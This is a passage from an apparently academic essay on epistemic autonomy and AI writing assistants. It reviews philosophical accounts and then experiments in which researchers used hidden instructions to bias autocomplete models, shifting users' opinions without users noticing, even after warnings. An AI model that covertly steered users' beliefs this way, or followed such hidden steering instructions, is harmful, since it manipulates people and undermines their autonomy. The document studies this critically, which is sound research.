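Instead, they describe four features that are typical of epistemic autonomy, each of which comes in degrees:

1. Figuring things out oneself.
2. Trusting others with good reason.
3. Forming beliefs without bypassing one's cognitive competences.
4. Believing conscientiously, which roughly means taking care to get things right.

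Their contrast between Agnes at nine and Agnes as a professional editor, both using Grammarly, makes sense in these terms. The child doesn't work out the correct spelling, and she probably trusts the program just because it is there. The program can't bypass a skill she doesn't have, but it may keep her from developing it. She may try hard and still have no way to check the result. The editor often doesn't work out the corrections herself either, but she knows what the program is good at, compares its suggestions with rules she understands, and rejects those that would spoil a sentence. Her autonomy remains high, so working everything out oneself can't be its most important feature.

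The contrast is harder to apply to a diary. An editor can study grammar for years, but nobody gets that kind of training in why they leave dinners. The diarist has an advantage over an editor because she was there and had the feelings herself, but she is more like the child in having no rules to check the suggestion against.

Bracker and van Woudenberg also identify "autonomy self-deception", in which someone keeps up an illusion of competence while becoming dependent. Ten years later, the editor might accept every correction at a glance and still call this checking. Asking her to reflect would not reveal the problem, because she would sincerely endorse each change, but planting some errors in the suggestions might. Since AI systems are opaque, users need calibrated trust, which is trust that matches the system's actual reliability.

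A weakness of this account is that its features are hard to weigh against each other. Two people could agree about everything Agnes did and still disagree about how autonomous she was. Kawall's *Epistemic Autonomy and the Shaping of Our Epistemic Lives* (2024) also combines self-governance, authenticity, self-creation and independence, and uses them to explain harms such as gaslighting.

### Autonomy in one area of life

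In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) study autonomy within particular domains. (This is Sarah Carter, not the Carter who discusses Truetemp.) A doctor, for example, could lose some autonomy in medical diagnosis and keep it everywhere else. Like most philosophers, they think autonomy requires both competence and authentic values, and they argue that AI can damage either one.

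Competence suffers because an AI's output usually looks the same whether it is right or wrong, so nothing prompts the user to stop relying on it and start thinking. "Overwhelmed" would look the same on the diarist's screen if it were exactly the right word. By contrast, a broken shovel looks broken, and a radiologist can see when a patient has not held their breath during a scan.

Buijsman and colleagues propose that a change in someone's values is authentic only if she could in principle become aware of it, because otherwise she can't judge whether it fits who she is. They consider unnoticed changes in values worse than lost skills because these changes are harder to detect and reverse. They also suggest "positive friction", a deliberate obstacle that makes the user stop and reflect, though they say it needs more testing.

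They don't think every loss of autonomy is a problem. A programmer who has become worse at coding alone may produce better code with an assistant. But if self-understanding counts as a domain, a loss there could spread to many other parts of a person's life, because people rely on it when they choose a job, apologize, or decide whether to see someone again.

### When the software acts first

In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) ask what happens when software anticipates what a person is about to do. They see the self as a continuing process that takes shape through relationships. An assistant can intercept this process in what a person produces, such as a document; in the context in which she acts, as when Siri reads her messages and tells her where to go next; or in how she relates to herself, including what she desires.

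One account describes two opposite risks. An assistant that adapts to a user's past preferences may make it harder for her to realize that she now wants something different, a result called the "essentialist self 2.0". A system designed to keep her engaged could instead learn to exploit how changeable her preferences are.

Schiller and colleagues also ask whether someone can fully own an action that an assistant predicted and carried out for her. This is a problem for the reflection test, because if the prediction is good, she will probably endorse the action even though she did none of the deciding. But accurate prediction alone is not enough for harm. A husband who orders his wife's usual dish takes nothing from her if she can still choose something else.

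Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026), in *Incorporating Machine-Others*, start from enactive theory, which treats thinking as something living beings do by interacting with the world and one another. Two people in conversation each have their own needs and limits, and meaning develops partly through the friction between them. A friend who has heard about the same problem ten times may get bored or worried, or try to change how the speaker sees it. A chatbot has nothing at stake, so the user alone sustains the meaning of the exchange. Cuffari and colleagues call this "susceptive sense-making".

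They distinguish two ways of taking up other people's words. Someone *incarnates* a colleague's phrase when she uses it and still hears the colleague in it. She *incorporates* it when it becomes her own and she becomes the kind of person who says it. The diarist might write "overwhelmed" for months, still hearing it as the app's word, before it becomes her own way of seeing her evenings.

Incorporation is not a harm in itself. People also incorporate tools, as a blind person does with a cane, and Cuffari and colleagues think this helps to create the identities people want to protect. They are more concerned about people rigidly adopting a chatbot's way of speaking, perhaps because a voice that belongs to nobody seems authoritative. But they think it would be hasty to ignore the possibility that chatbots can also increase a user's autonomy, and they point out that using one can prompt reflection.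 Someone who asks Claude for a more professional email, and notices that it removed the contractions, may start to think about what makes writing sound professional.

### An argument that suggestions do harm

Together, these accounts support a better argument than the complaint that the words came from a machine:

1. A person's understanding of herself is her own to the extent that she reached it, or can still revise it, through her own judgment.
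2. The words she settles on partly shape that understanding.
3. An assistant that suggests words before she has worked out her thought affects which ones she settles on, and it ranks them by how probable or pleasing they are rather than by whether they fit her.
4. She usually can't tell when this has happened, so she doesn't correct for it.
5. With repetition, the resulting view of herself becomes hard to give up.
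6. Therefore, regular use reduces her epistemic autonomy about herself, even if she could easily have rejected each suggestion.

Beth's case is a good reason to think that present endorsement isn't enough, though someone who thinks it is would have trouble accepting Premise 1. Premise 2 follows from the view that how people interpret their feelings partly determines what those feelings are, though it holds for some feelings more than others, as the fear of flying shows.

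One claim in premise 3 is that early suggestions change the words people choose, which only experiments can test. The other, about ranking, is partly wrong because the probabilities depend on what she has already written. A model with a full account of the evening might well rank the right word first. The premise is most plausible when her entries are short and vague, which is also when she is most likely to want help.

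Premise 4 can hold even though the word is right there on the screen, because she can't see the words that the model ranked lower and may not notice that she has stopped looking for a word herself. *Epistemic Autonomy & LLM-Enhanced Deliberation* (2026), a conference paper, describes the risk of adopting someone else's phrasing too early as the one that "truly expresses what one really wants to say". This can happen with a human partner too, so the case against assistants depends on it happening more often with them or going uncorrected for longer.

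Premise 5 has the least support. A repeated description could become a fixed part of the diarist's self-image, but her other experiences can counter it. Ruth may ask her why she left, or she may enjoy a crowded party. Settling this would require studies that follow people for months. Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion concerns only one part of the diarist's autonomy, and she may gain in another.

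Influence on thinking can be harmful even when no one intends it to be. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) argues that nudges, which steer people by framing their choices, could erode autonomy at the scale of AI, even though they initially seemed to preserve liberty. It proposes instead an assistant that supports open-ended inquiry, as in a Socratic dialogue.

### Replies to the argument

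One reply comes from the extended mind thesis, the view that tools can literally be part of a person's mind. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who looks up a museum's address in the notebook he always carries. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people. If an assistant is part of the diarist's mind in the same way, its suggestions may be part of her own thinking.

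This comparison works well for a program that finds the diarist's old entries, but less well for completions, because Otto put the address in the notebook himself, while the diarist has never approved most of what the model might suggest. Being part of someone's mind may also not be enough. Carter imagines an improved device that rewires Truetemp's brain so thoroughly that its readings come from an integrated ability of his own. Truetemp still doesn't seem to know the temperature, because the device compels him to believe the readings.

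Another reply is that all thought depends on language and other people, and that losing an ability to a tool is often fine. Aylsworth and Castro (2024), in *Should I Use ChatGPT to Write My Papers?*, accept much of this even though they think students should write their own humanities papers. They note that most people can't grow their own food, and that schools don't need to prepare students for an apocalypse. It also doesn't matter who writes the words down, since Milton dictated *Paradise Lost* and was still its author.

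Aylsworth and Castro argue that the ideas in a piece of writing and their expression should be the writer's own, because people have a duty to protect their capacity to set and pursue goals. By this standard, a student who uses a spell-checker is still the author of an essay, but a student who has a chatbot generate all of it is not. A single suggested word can supply the whole point of a sentence, as it would in "I left the dinner early because I felt", even though accepting one word seems closer to spell-checking. So this reply shows that dependence isn't always harmful, but premises 3 to 5 concern a more specific kind.

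The most morally important reply concerns people who struggle to express themselves. Someone with aphasia, a language difficulty that often follows a stroke, may know what she feels but be unable to find the word. Without suggestions, she may have to stay silent or let a relative speak for her. *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Christman, 2025) mentions the philosopher Joel Anderson's comparison with social models of disability, which emphasize how a person's surroundings enable or disable them. Anderson holds that technology can help make an autonomous life possible.

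*Epistemic Autonomy & LLM-Enhanced Deliberation* also includes articulacy among the abilities that epistemic autonomy depends on, so an assistant that makes people more articulate could increase their autonomy. But people who struggle to produce a word may also struggle to reject a suggestion that is nearly right. This seems a good reason to offer them several words and make refusal easy, but not to take the assistant away.

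### Four tests on one accepted word

Suppose the diarist pauses after "I felt" and accepts the model's suggestion, "overwhelmed". She rereads the sentence and thinks it sounds right. In fact the restaurant was only a little loud, and she was very envious of Ruth. A hidden instruction had made the model favor warm, encouraging words.

| Test | Is the belief autonomous? | What could change the answer |
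|---|---|---|
| Reflection | Yes, if her quick agreement would survive more thought | A question about Ruth that made her withdraw the word |
| History | Only if she would still accept the word after learning about the instruction | Her attitude to the company or to AI |
| Competence | Partly, because she was tired and the sentence read easily; on Carter's condition yes, because she can still drop the belief | Finding that she could no longer give it up |
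| Relational | It depends on whether the assistant generally helps her to understand herself and leaves her free to question it | Evidence from months of use |

The tests give different results on the same facts. A belief she had hardly thought about would pass the history test if she didn't mind the instruction. If she did mind, the belief would fail, even if she had kept it after an hour's careful thought.

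Suppose the assistant had instead suggested "envious" and she had accepted it just as quickly. Her belief would be true, but she would have used her judgment no more than before. A person can therefore form a true belief without exercising autonomy. She could also think it through carefully on her own and wrongly conclude that she left because she was tired.

### How to read the evidence

Researchers can't measure autonomy directly, but these tests suggest what to look for. A study needs a record of what people thought beforehand, or a comparison group that wrote without help. Otherwise, someone who changed her mind may look the same as someone who found words for an old opinion. It also helps to know why a suggestion worked. People may well have used their judgment if it gave them a good reason, but they probably relied less on their judgment if a weak suggestion works just as well when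 it is fluent and well timed.

Researchers can apply Christman's test by telling participants how the suggestions came about and asking whether they stand by their answers. These self-reports are not enough, because people can sincerely believe they checked something they barely read. Planting wrong suggestions and counting how many people catch them would also help.

How long the change lasts also matters, because Carter's condition requires a belief that is hard to give up. A shift that disappears by the next day is much weaker evidence of harm than one that survives contrary evidence. The choice of participants matters because results for novices may not hold for experts, and fluent writers may have less to gain than people with aphasia. To learn about self-understanding, researchers have to ask people about their own feelings, motives or past, not only about public issues.

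## Controlled experiments on autocomplete and opinions

The largest experiments on AI suggestions cover public issues, so they can't show whether an assistant changes how people understand themselves. They are much better evidence on the two earlier steps, changes in what people write and in what they believe, because researchers randomly assign participants to write with the assistant or alone.

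### Is social media good for society?

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large test. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society, in reply to a post on a mock-up of Reddit. About a third wrote alone. The rest had a writing assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that was set to argue that social media is either good or bad. When a participant paused for about a second and a half, a suggestion began to appear letter by letter, and the participant could accept it word by word with the tab key.

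A hidden instruction at the start of the text kept the model on the intended side until a participant argued firmly for the opposite view. The model then followed the participant, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. With this change, independent raters judged that 86% of the full sentences the model suggested supported the intended side.

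The raters also labeled the sentences in the finished posts. People who wrote without an assistant argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and that it is bad in 38%. Jakesch and colleagues report that people with the favorable assistant were 2.04 times "more likely" to argue that it is good (95% confidence interval 1.83 to 2.30), and that people with the critical one were 2.0 times more likely to argue that it is bad (1.79 to 2.24).

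These are almost certainly odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds are the share of sentences that make the argument divided by the share that don't. Doubling the odds raises a 28% share to about 44%, while doubling the share itself raises it to 56%. The figures come from a logistic regression, which normally produces odds ratios, and the other results rule out a doubled share. If 76% of the sentences in the critical group had attacked social media, another 37% would have had to praise it to produce the average opinion the researchers report for the posts, for a total above 100%.

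Some of the assistant's influence came from convenience. It had more effect on people who finished in under 160 seconds than on those who took four to six minutes, but it clearly affected the slower writers too. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant.

Participants then gave their own opinion in a survey. Of those who had written alone, 35% said social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favorable assistant. This attitude shift, a measured change in stated opinion after an exposure, was 0.22 standard deviations for the favorable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, which psychologists would usually call small. Most people would presumably have given the same answer without the assistant.

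Few participants noticed the bias. Only 10% of those whose views matched the assistant's suggestions said the suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose views differed. Only about 14% guessed that the experiment might be about the assistant's effect on opinions, so probably few were trying to please the researchers.

A minor result bears more directly on self-knowledge. Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end to ask participants what they had thought before the task, because people who have just stated a view may feel committed to it. The assistant had affected these answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. Some people may have misremembered their old opinion as closer to their new one, but others may just have wanted to sound consistent.

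### Testing the arguments separately

The social media experiment left open whether people had simply read some good arguments, and it had no reliable record of what they thought beforehand. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people.

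*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardized testing in education. One group wrote alone. Another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favor testing. A third group saw a fixed list of the same kind of arguments, then wrote without the tool. Afterward, everyone answered a survey with the key question hidden among unrelated ones.

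People who used the tool were nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a scale from 1 for "no" to 5 for "yes", with 3 for "not sure". The average would shift by half a point if half the people moved one step, for instance from "not sure" to a mild yes.

The suggestions also had more effect than the list. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the paper, concluded that the information in the suggestions does not fully explain their influence. That qualification seems right, since reading alone can also change opinions. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment with 2,004 people. Those who saw an AI summary on a mock search page reported attitudes closer to the summary's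 position, and the shift was greater when the summary was at the top of the page.

The list appeared once, before anyone had started writing, and people could skim it, whereas autocomplete suggestions appeared while the writer was looking for something to say and fitted the sentence on the screen. The comparison is therefore good evidence that delivery matters, but it doesn't show whether the timing, the fit or accepting the suggestions made the difference.

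The second experiment, with 1,097 people, recorded participants' opinions weeks before they wrote, so the researchers could compare each person's later answer with their earlier one. The earlier experiments had not allowed this comparison. Each participant wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with suggestions from GPT-4 that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. When one participant typed "In my view", the tool added that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People with the tool moved from their earlier opinions toward the position its suggestions favored, while people without it did not. Across the paper's two experiments, about three quarters of those who used the tool called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most denied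 that it had influenced them.

The new opinions may still be reasonable. The Eighth Amendment is a real consideration, and someone who had never thought about it might have good reason to change her mind. But in the social media experiment, people were randomly assigned to see one side's reasons, and their opinions moved toward that side. They were judging half of the material while believing they had seen a fair selection.

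Mor Naaman, the senior researcher on the team, worries most about scale. He told Science News that changing the minds of 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election. For that to happen, the changes measured in a survey would have to last until polling day, and nobody has tested whether they do.

### Why warnings did not help

In the second experiment, some participants learned before writing that the tool was biased, and others learned it immediately afterward. Neither message reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci had expected the warnings to work because similar ones have helped people resist misinformation. With 1,097 people divided among at least four groups, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but it should have detected one large enough to eliminate the shift.

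One possible reason is that a general warning gives people little information they can use. Someone who knows her bathroom scale is wrong, but not by how much, can't work out her weight. Similarly, a writer who knows the suggestions lean one way still has to work out which arguments she would have thought of without them. This counts against the idea that people fail to correct for an assistant's influence only because nobody has told them about it.

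Telling participants about the bias afterward comes close to Christman's history test, because they still reported the shifted opinion once they knew. We can't tell from the survey answers whether they reconsidered the arguments and still found them convincing, or whether they couldn't undo the change. The second possibility would be more worrying on Carter's account.

Other interventions do change how people use suggestions. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) showed some of their 149 Indian and American participants a chart of the values that the assistant supposedly held. The AI-written share of the final essay was on average 20% lower among people who saw the chart. Most of the suggestions were neutral on those values, so people seem to have become warier in general rather than better at spotting bias.

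In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students had to justify in writing their decisions about AI suggestions for revising academic work. The paper reports that this made them better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones, although some wrote only superficial justifications. That is a more useful kind of caution, but academic suggestions can be plainly right or wrong in a way that a view on the death penalty can't.

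Both results concern the text that people accept, but accepting less text may not protect their opinions. Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings work only if they appear beside each suggestion. Naaman writes down his thoughts before he asks AI for help, so that he knows the original idea was his.

### People who accepted nothing

In the standardized testing experiment, about 30% of the people who had the tool never accepted a suggested word. Dolan reports the same shift in opinion among them. If so, an assistant could influence people who think they are ignoring it.

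Williams-Ceci's own wording is a little less definite. She told Dolan that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions". This could mean that these participants' attitudes shifted, or that the average for the whole group shifted with them counted in, which would be true even if only the other 70% had changed their minds.

Even on the stronger reading, the participants who refused suggestions may have differed from the control group from the start. The assistant was assigned at random, but participants chose whether to accept its suggestions. In the social media experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less. If that happened here too, the refusers began with a lower opinion of testing than the control group, and comparing the two would understate how far they moved. But a teacher who already favored testing and knew exactly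 what she wanted to write would also have had little use for suggestions. Enough teachers like her would make the refusers look persuaded when they had not moved. We can't tell from the control group how the refusers differed, because nobody in it had suggestions to refuse.

Writers who accept no suggestions can still be influenced by them. A writer can read a suggestion, dismiss it, and then make the same point in her own words. Bhat and colleagues found that suggestions led writers to judge whether they agreed, at the expense of producing their own ideas, and this can happen even if they never press tab. A cleaner experiment would disable the tab key for a random half of the participants, so that they could see the suggestions but not insert them.

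### Three explanations for the shift

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the cause, and she named three possibilities from older research on writing and attitudes.

One possible explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding inconsistent thoughts or acting against one's beliefs. A woman who opposes standardized tests and notices that she has just praised them could relieve the discomfort by deciding the tests are not so bad. If dissonance is the cause, people who wrote against their own views should feel uneasy and change their opinions the most. Their opinions should also change more if they felt free to write something else, because a person who had no choice already has an excuse.

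Self-perception theory holds that people without a firm attitude work out what they think by looking at what they have done, much as an observer would. The explanation doesn't depend on discomfort. The woman reads her essay and concludes that she must be fairly keen on testing. This is the detective view of self-knowledge, except that the machine supplied some of the evidence. The theory predicts the largest shifts among people whose views were weak, and little or no shift among those who regard the words as the machine's.

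On the biased scanning account, the suggestions bring one side's arguments to mind, and those arguments are still the easiest to recall when the survey begins. This can happen even if the writer accepts none of the suggestions. The shift in opinion should fade as the arguments become harder to recall, and it should shrink if someone asks the writer to think of points for the other side.

A large recent experiment that did not involve AI found little support for dissonance theory. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories. Some had to write arguments for an unpopular university policy, usually higher tuition fees, and the researchers either reminded them that they could refuse or just told them to write. Other students wrote about a neutral topic. Arguing for the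 policy made students more favorable to it by 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.34). But the reminder made no detectable difference, and the students who felt most uncomfortable ended up less favorable, the opposite of what the theory suggests.

In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied to critics that these results do not disprove the theory. They also accepted that the students who were simply told to write felt freer than such groups usually do, which could have hidden a difference.

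The shift in the tuition study was about as large as the one in the social media experiment, so making a one-sided case may have much the same effect whatever prompts it. But the students knew they were writing on instruction, while people with a biased assistant mostly thought they were giving their own opinion with help they considered balanced.

*On the Inconclusiveness of "Crucial" Cognitive Tests of Dissonance Versus Self-Perception Theories* (1975) argues that dissonance and self-perception theories can each account for the results the other predicts, so measuring attitudes alone will not decide between them. One way around this is to interfere with the discomfort that dissonance theory predicts. In *Dissonance and the pill*, Zanna and Cooper (1974) had 77 male college freshmen write essays against their own views after taking a pill. Those who believed the pill would make them feel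 aroused did not change their attitudes, presumably because they blamed their unease on the pill.

An experiment on autocomplete could use this idea. Participants would state an opinion and then, weeks later, write with the same biased assistant. Researchers would randomly assign each person to the standard version or to one of the three changes below.

| Change to the standard version | If dissonance is the cause | If self-perception is the cause | If biased scanning is the cause |
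|---|---|---|---|
| Writers see the suggestions but can't insert them, and must argue for the opinion they stated earlier | Shift disappears, since nothing conflicts | Shift disappears, since the essay shows their old view | Much of the shift remains |
| Writers hear that a background hum makes many people uneasy | Shift shrinks | Shift remains | Shift remains |
| Writers must list arguments for the other side before the survey | Most of the shift remains | Most of the shift remains | Shift shrinks |

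The results might well be mixed, because more than one of these processes could be at work. The experiment would also be expensive. If the total shift is only 0.2 standard deviations, as in the social media experiment, detecting a halving of that shift would take roughly 1,600 people per group, though accounting for participants' earlier opinions would reduce that number somewhat.

The answer would matter for both autonomy and design. If biased scanning is the cause, people are weighing real arguments but too few of them, and an assistant could help by supplying the rest. Self-perception would be more troubling, because people would mistake a sentence that a machine had proposed for evidence of what they had believed all along, and showing them more arguments about testing would not correct that.

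### Suggestions that counter a stereotype

Biased suggestions could also be used to improve opinions. Liu, Lee and Bai (2026), in *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, tested this with 672 people, who compared two candidates for a financial analyst job, Jennifer and John, with equally good résumés. After reading the résumés, participants wrote about 150 words on each candidate from memory, with suggestions from GPT-4o. The suggestions for John were always neutral, while those for Jennifer were neutral, stereotypically feminine ("warm and friendly") or stereotypically masculine ("courageous and decisive"), depending on the group.

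With neutral suggestions, participants offered Jennifer an average salary of $64,132 and John $65,116, a gap of $984. With masculine suggestions the gap was $356 and no longer statistically significant. Liu and colleagues describe this as eliminating the gap, which is too strong. They tested each group separately, and finding a significant gap in one group but not the other does not establish that the gaps differ. About 45% of participants given masculine suggestions would hire Jennifer, compared with 41% of those given neutral ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

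Participants who saw masculine suggestions also liked Jennifer less. In that group, 126 people said they would enjoy working with her more than with John, compared with 149 in the group with neutral suggestions. Liu and colleagues see a possible backlash against a woman who breaks expectations. A simpler explanation is the wording of the suggestions. When a participant was writing something critical, the masculine suggestions could include "less approachable in group settings" and "takes charge too much", and anyone who had just written that about Jennifer might expect to enjoy working with her less. The participants' own evaluations also stayed on the screen while they rated her character, so some may have based their ratings on what they had written and not on a new impression.

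The case for using such a tool is that the participants' judgment was already biased. With neutral suggestions, they offered a woman less money than an equally qualified man, and suggestions that pushed the other way could make their evaluation fairer. A hiring decision also affects someone else's income, so the writer's freedom from influence matters less than it would in a diary.

But the method works without the writer noticing, which is also what makes the other experiments worrying. Liu and colleagues regard this as an advantage over diversity training, which requires people to recognize their own bias and has a mixed record. It also means the writer can't object when the correction is wrong. To make the suggestions more masculine or feminine, the researchers gave the model a slightly altered version of a letter from Jennifer's internship supervisor. The model could therefore suggest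 things about her that the real file did not support, and participants would have had trouble noticing, because they no longer had the résumés in front of them.

An employer who wanted fairer evaluations could show people the two résumés again, side by side, while they write. This might have less effect than a hidden nudge, but it would give evaluators a reason to pay Jennifer the same as John.

### How far the results extend

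In all of these experiments, the researchers biased the assistant on purpose. Ordinary assistants will usually be less one-sided, and Jakesch and colleagues' trouble keeping GPT-3 on its assigned side suggests that a model without such instructions may often follow the writer's own view. Such a model could still do harm, because models can lean one way without anyone intending it, and people often leave AI text unchanged. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), researchers asked 1,501 British adults to edit AI-generated paragraphs to reflect their own political opinions. The participants made changes only 23% of the time.

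The models used, GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, are also well behind the assistants that people use now. A better model might make more persuasive suggestions, which would increase the effect, or it might be better at working out what the writer actually thinks and suggesting that, which would reduce it. It is therefore hard to guess how the size of the effect has changed.

The experiments all surveyed participants' opinions soon after they wrote. Jakesch and colleagues expected the shift in their experiment to be temporary, and Williams-Ceci says it is unclear whether the effect lasts for weeks or builds up with repeated use. A person who uses autocomplete every day may get used to it and give it less attention, or may see the same view so often that it becomes hard to abandon.

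For questions about self-understanding, the most important limit of these experiments is that they covered public topics. In another experiment, summarized in the US National Science Foundation's public archive, 200 people introduced themselves to others with the help of sentence completions. The researchers had trained the model to favor one of three subjects: interests, work or hospitality. The results suggested that the model could change which subjects people chose to talk about when presenting themselves, though not necessarily how they saw themselves.

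People may be easier or harder to influence about their own lives than about political issues. A diarist describing a dinner remembers some of it, which might make them harder to influence than the people who wrote about fracking, few of whom had ever seen a well. But many people have firmer opinions about the death penalty than about why they went home early from a dinner, and self-perception theory predicts that suggestions will have the most influence where a person's own view is weakest.

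## Recordings of the writing process and tests of memory for who wrote what

Most people in the autocomplete experiments denied that the assistant had influenced them, although their opinions had moved toward its position. They may have missed the influence while writing, or later forgotten what came from the assistant. Researchers have studied the first possibility by showing writers recordings of their sessions, and the second by testing people's memory a week later.

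### What writers said about their own recordings

Bhat and colleagues asked 19 people in the United States and Britain to write about social media with an assistant that either praised or criticized it. Right afterward, each writer watched a replay of their text and the assistant's suggestions appearing on the screen. An interviewer paused the replay at important moments and asked what the writer had been thinking.

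In the interviews, Bhat and colleagues found a common sequence that they call reactive writing. People began in the usual way, by recalling something relevant, such as friends they had made online during the pandemic. When they paused to work out the next point, a suggestion appeared and they stopped to read it. One participant, a trained writer, said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

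Participants then asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion, which takes less effort than deciding what to say. Their standard for accepting suggestions was often low. One participant accepted sentences because they didn't contradict the planned argument, and another took the polished prose as a sign of expertise. Two came to trust the assistant so much that they started pressing tab to accept sentences before reading them in full.

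After accepting a suggestion, people made it more their own by shortening it, replacing "however" with "but", or adding an example from their own lives. They usually kept the main idea. One participant accepted a general sentence about social media connecting people, then added a personal experience to explain "'why' I said it", although the assistant had supplied the claim.

Even rejected suggestions sometimes influenced what people wrote about. Two participants who disagreed with their assistant wrote arguments against its points. Three of the 19 found the suggestions a constant intrusion, and the trained writer tried to type fast enough to stop them from appearing.

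An earlier study, *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (Bhat, Agashe and colleagues, 2022), found some of the same behavior. Fourteen amateur writers in India reviewed one film alone and another with suggestions from GPT-2, a small early language model that the researchers had trained further on either favorable or unfavorable reviews. The writers thought aloud as they worked. One rejected a suggestion that the film's writing was "also pretty good", but then wrote that the writing was weird, and later explained that the suggestion had supplied the topic.

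Writers whose opinion of the film matched the model's bias didn't notice the bias, while those who strongly disagreed usually noticed it and mostly resisted. Some of the writers in between were the most persuadable. One began with a mildly positive review and became more critical, believing that the suggestions reflected what the internet thought of the film.

In the 2022 study, writers often gave up their own wording but were never observed giving up an idea they had already formed. But one participant in the 2026 interviews had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media and ended up discussing fake news and harassment. Timing may partly explain the difference, since many of the 2026 participants said that suggestions arrived before they had finished thinking. If so, a diarist who has already settled on "envious" is fairly unlikely to switch to a suggested "overwhelmed",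 but one who has just typed "I felt" and stopped is more likely to accept it.

These accounts may be unreliable because people who have to explain their choices tend to produce plausible reasons, as the students in the poster experiment seem to have done. The interviewers also asked a leading question, "What did this suggestion make you think?", when the suggestion may not have made the writer think anything. The replay couldn't show what people had been thinking, although it could remind them of what had been on the screen.

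### How far the suggested topics spread

To get evidence that doesn't depend on people's explanations, Bhat and colleagues analyzed logs of 1,291 sessions from the earlier social media experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. Writers had an assistant in 829 sessions and worked alone in the other 462.

The timings support what people said about interruption. Writers with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it on average, but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people who wrote alone. Suggestions were on their screens for around 110 seconds of a roughly 250-second session. The researchers calculated that if the people writing alone had used the same tool, their pauses would have triggered suggestions that were on screen for only 72 seconds. Writers with the assistant probably spent the extra 40 seconds or so reading suggestions and deciding what to do with them.

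The researchers then used a language model to sort the suggestions and the essays into 20 topics. With the critical assistant, "addiction and distraction" made up 18.6% of the suggestions and 14.5% of the finished text. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that the topic appeared in a person's essay by 3.97 (95% confidence interval 3.65 to 4.23). Some of this increase came from suggested text that people accepted, but when the researchers counted only the words people typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high (1.50 to 1.82).

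If 20% of people would have written about loneliness without seeing a suggestion on it, an odds ratio of 3.97 would raise that to about 50%, and one of 1.65 would raise it to about 29%. If the suggestions caused the whole difference, the smaller increase means that roughly one extra person in eleven would have written about loneliness in their own words.

The 1.65 figure may overstate the suggestions' influence on writers, because writers also influenced the suggestions. Someone who starts a sentence about lonely teenagers will see suggestions about loneliness. The figure may also be too low, because a person who accepts a sentence on loneliness has less need to write another. Bhat and colleagues say their work is not strictly causal. Researchers could settle the matter by randomly choosing which topic the assistant brings up at each pause.

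The evidence that the assistant changed the topics overall is better, because people were randomly assigned to a version. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their essays to addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, and people with the favorable assistant devoted more to global connections.

### What feeling in control shows

The writers in the interviews felt in control throughout. One was sure the assistant had not influenced them, "because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions". Another noticed that the essay had moved away from a neutral starting point but didn't mind.

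They were right that nobody had forced a sentence on them, but being able to reject a suggestion is different from deciding what to consider. A committee member who can vote down every motion may still have no say in what the committee discusses. Bhat and colleagues make a similar comparison with the news, quoting Bernard Cohen's remark that the press "is stunningly successful in telling people what to think about".

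A topic isn't harmful just because the writer didn't think of it. The researchers supplied the essay question. One participant said that misinformation and hate speech would never have come to mind without the assistant, but these are real problems, and an essay on social media is arguably better for mentioning them.

But the selection was one-sided. The participant who had planned to write about the benefits accepted the critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Checking each sentence this way was reasonable, but it couldn't reveal that the assistant had been set up to criticize. Another participant recalled thinking less and less about the advantages as the suggestions continued. People who press tab before reading to the end of a sentence are also no longer using the control they feel they have.

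A writer's feeling of control is good evidence that they could have refused the assistant's words, but weak evidence about where the ideas came from. A better test would be to have people write their points down before the assistant starts, then check which ones remain in the finished text. If the original points remain alongside some new ones, the assistant has probably helped. If they are gone and the writer can't explain why, the feeling of control is much less reassuring.

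One encouraging finding for self-understanding is that several people in the interviews rejected suggestions that didn't match their own experience. One explained, "that was not the thing I experienced". The diarist could likewise reject a suggestion that she had left because of an argument, since there wasn't one. Her memory would be less help if the assistant suggested "overwhelmed", because that word could describe almost any evening she was glad to leave.

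### How people work out where a thought came from

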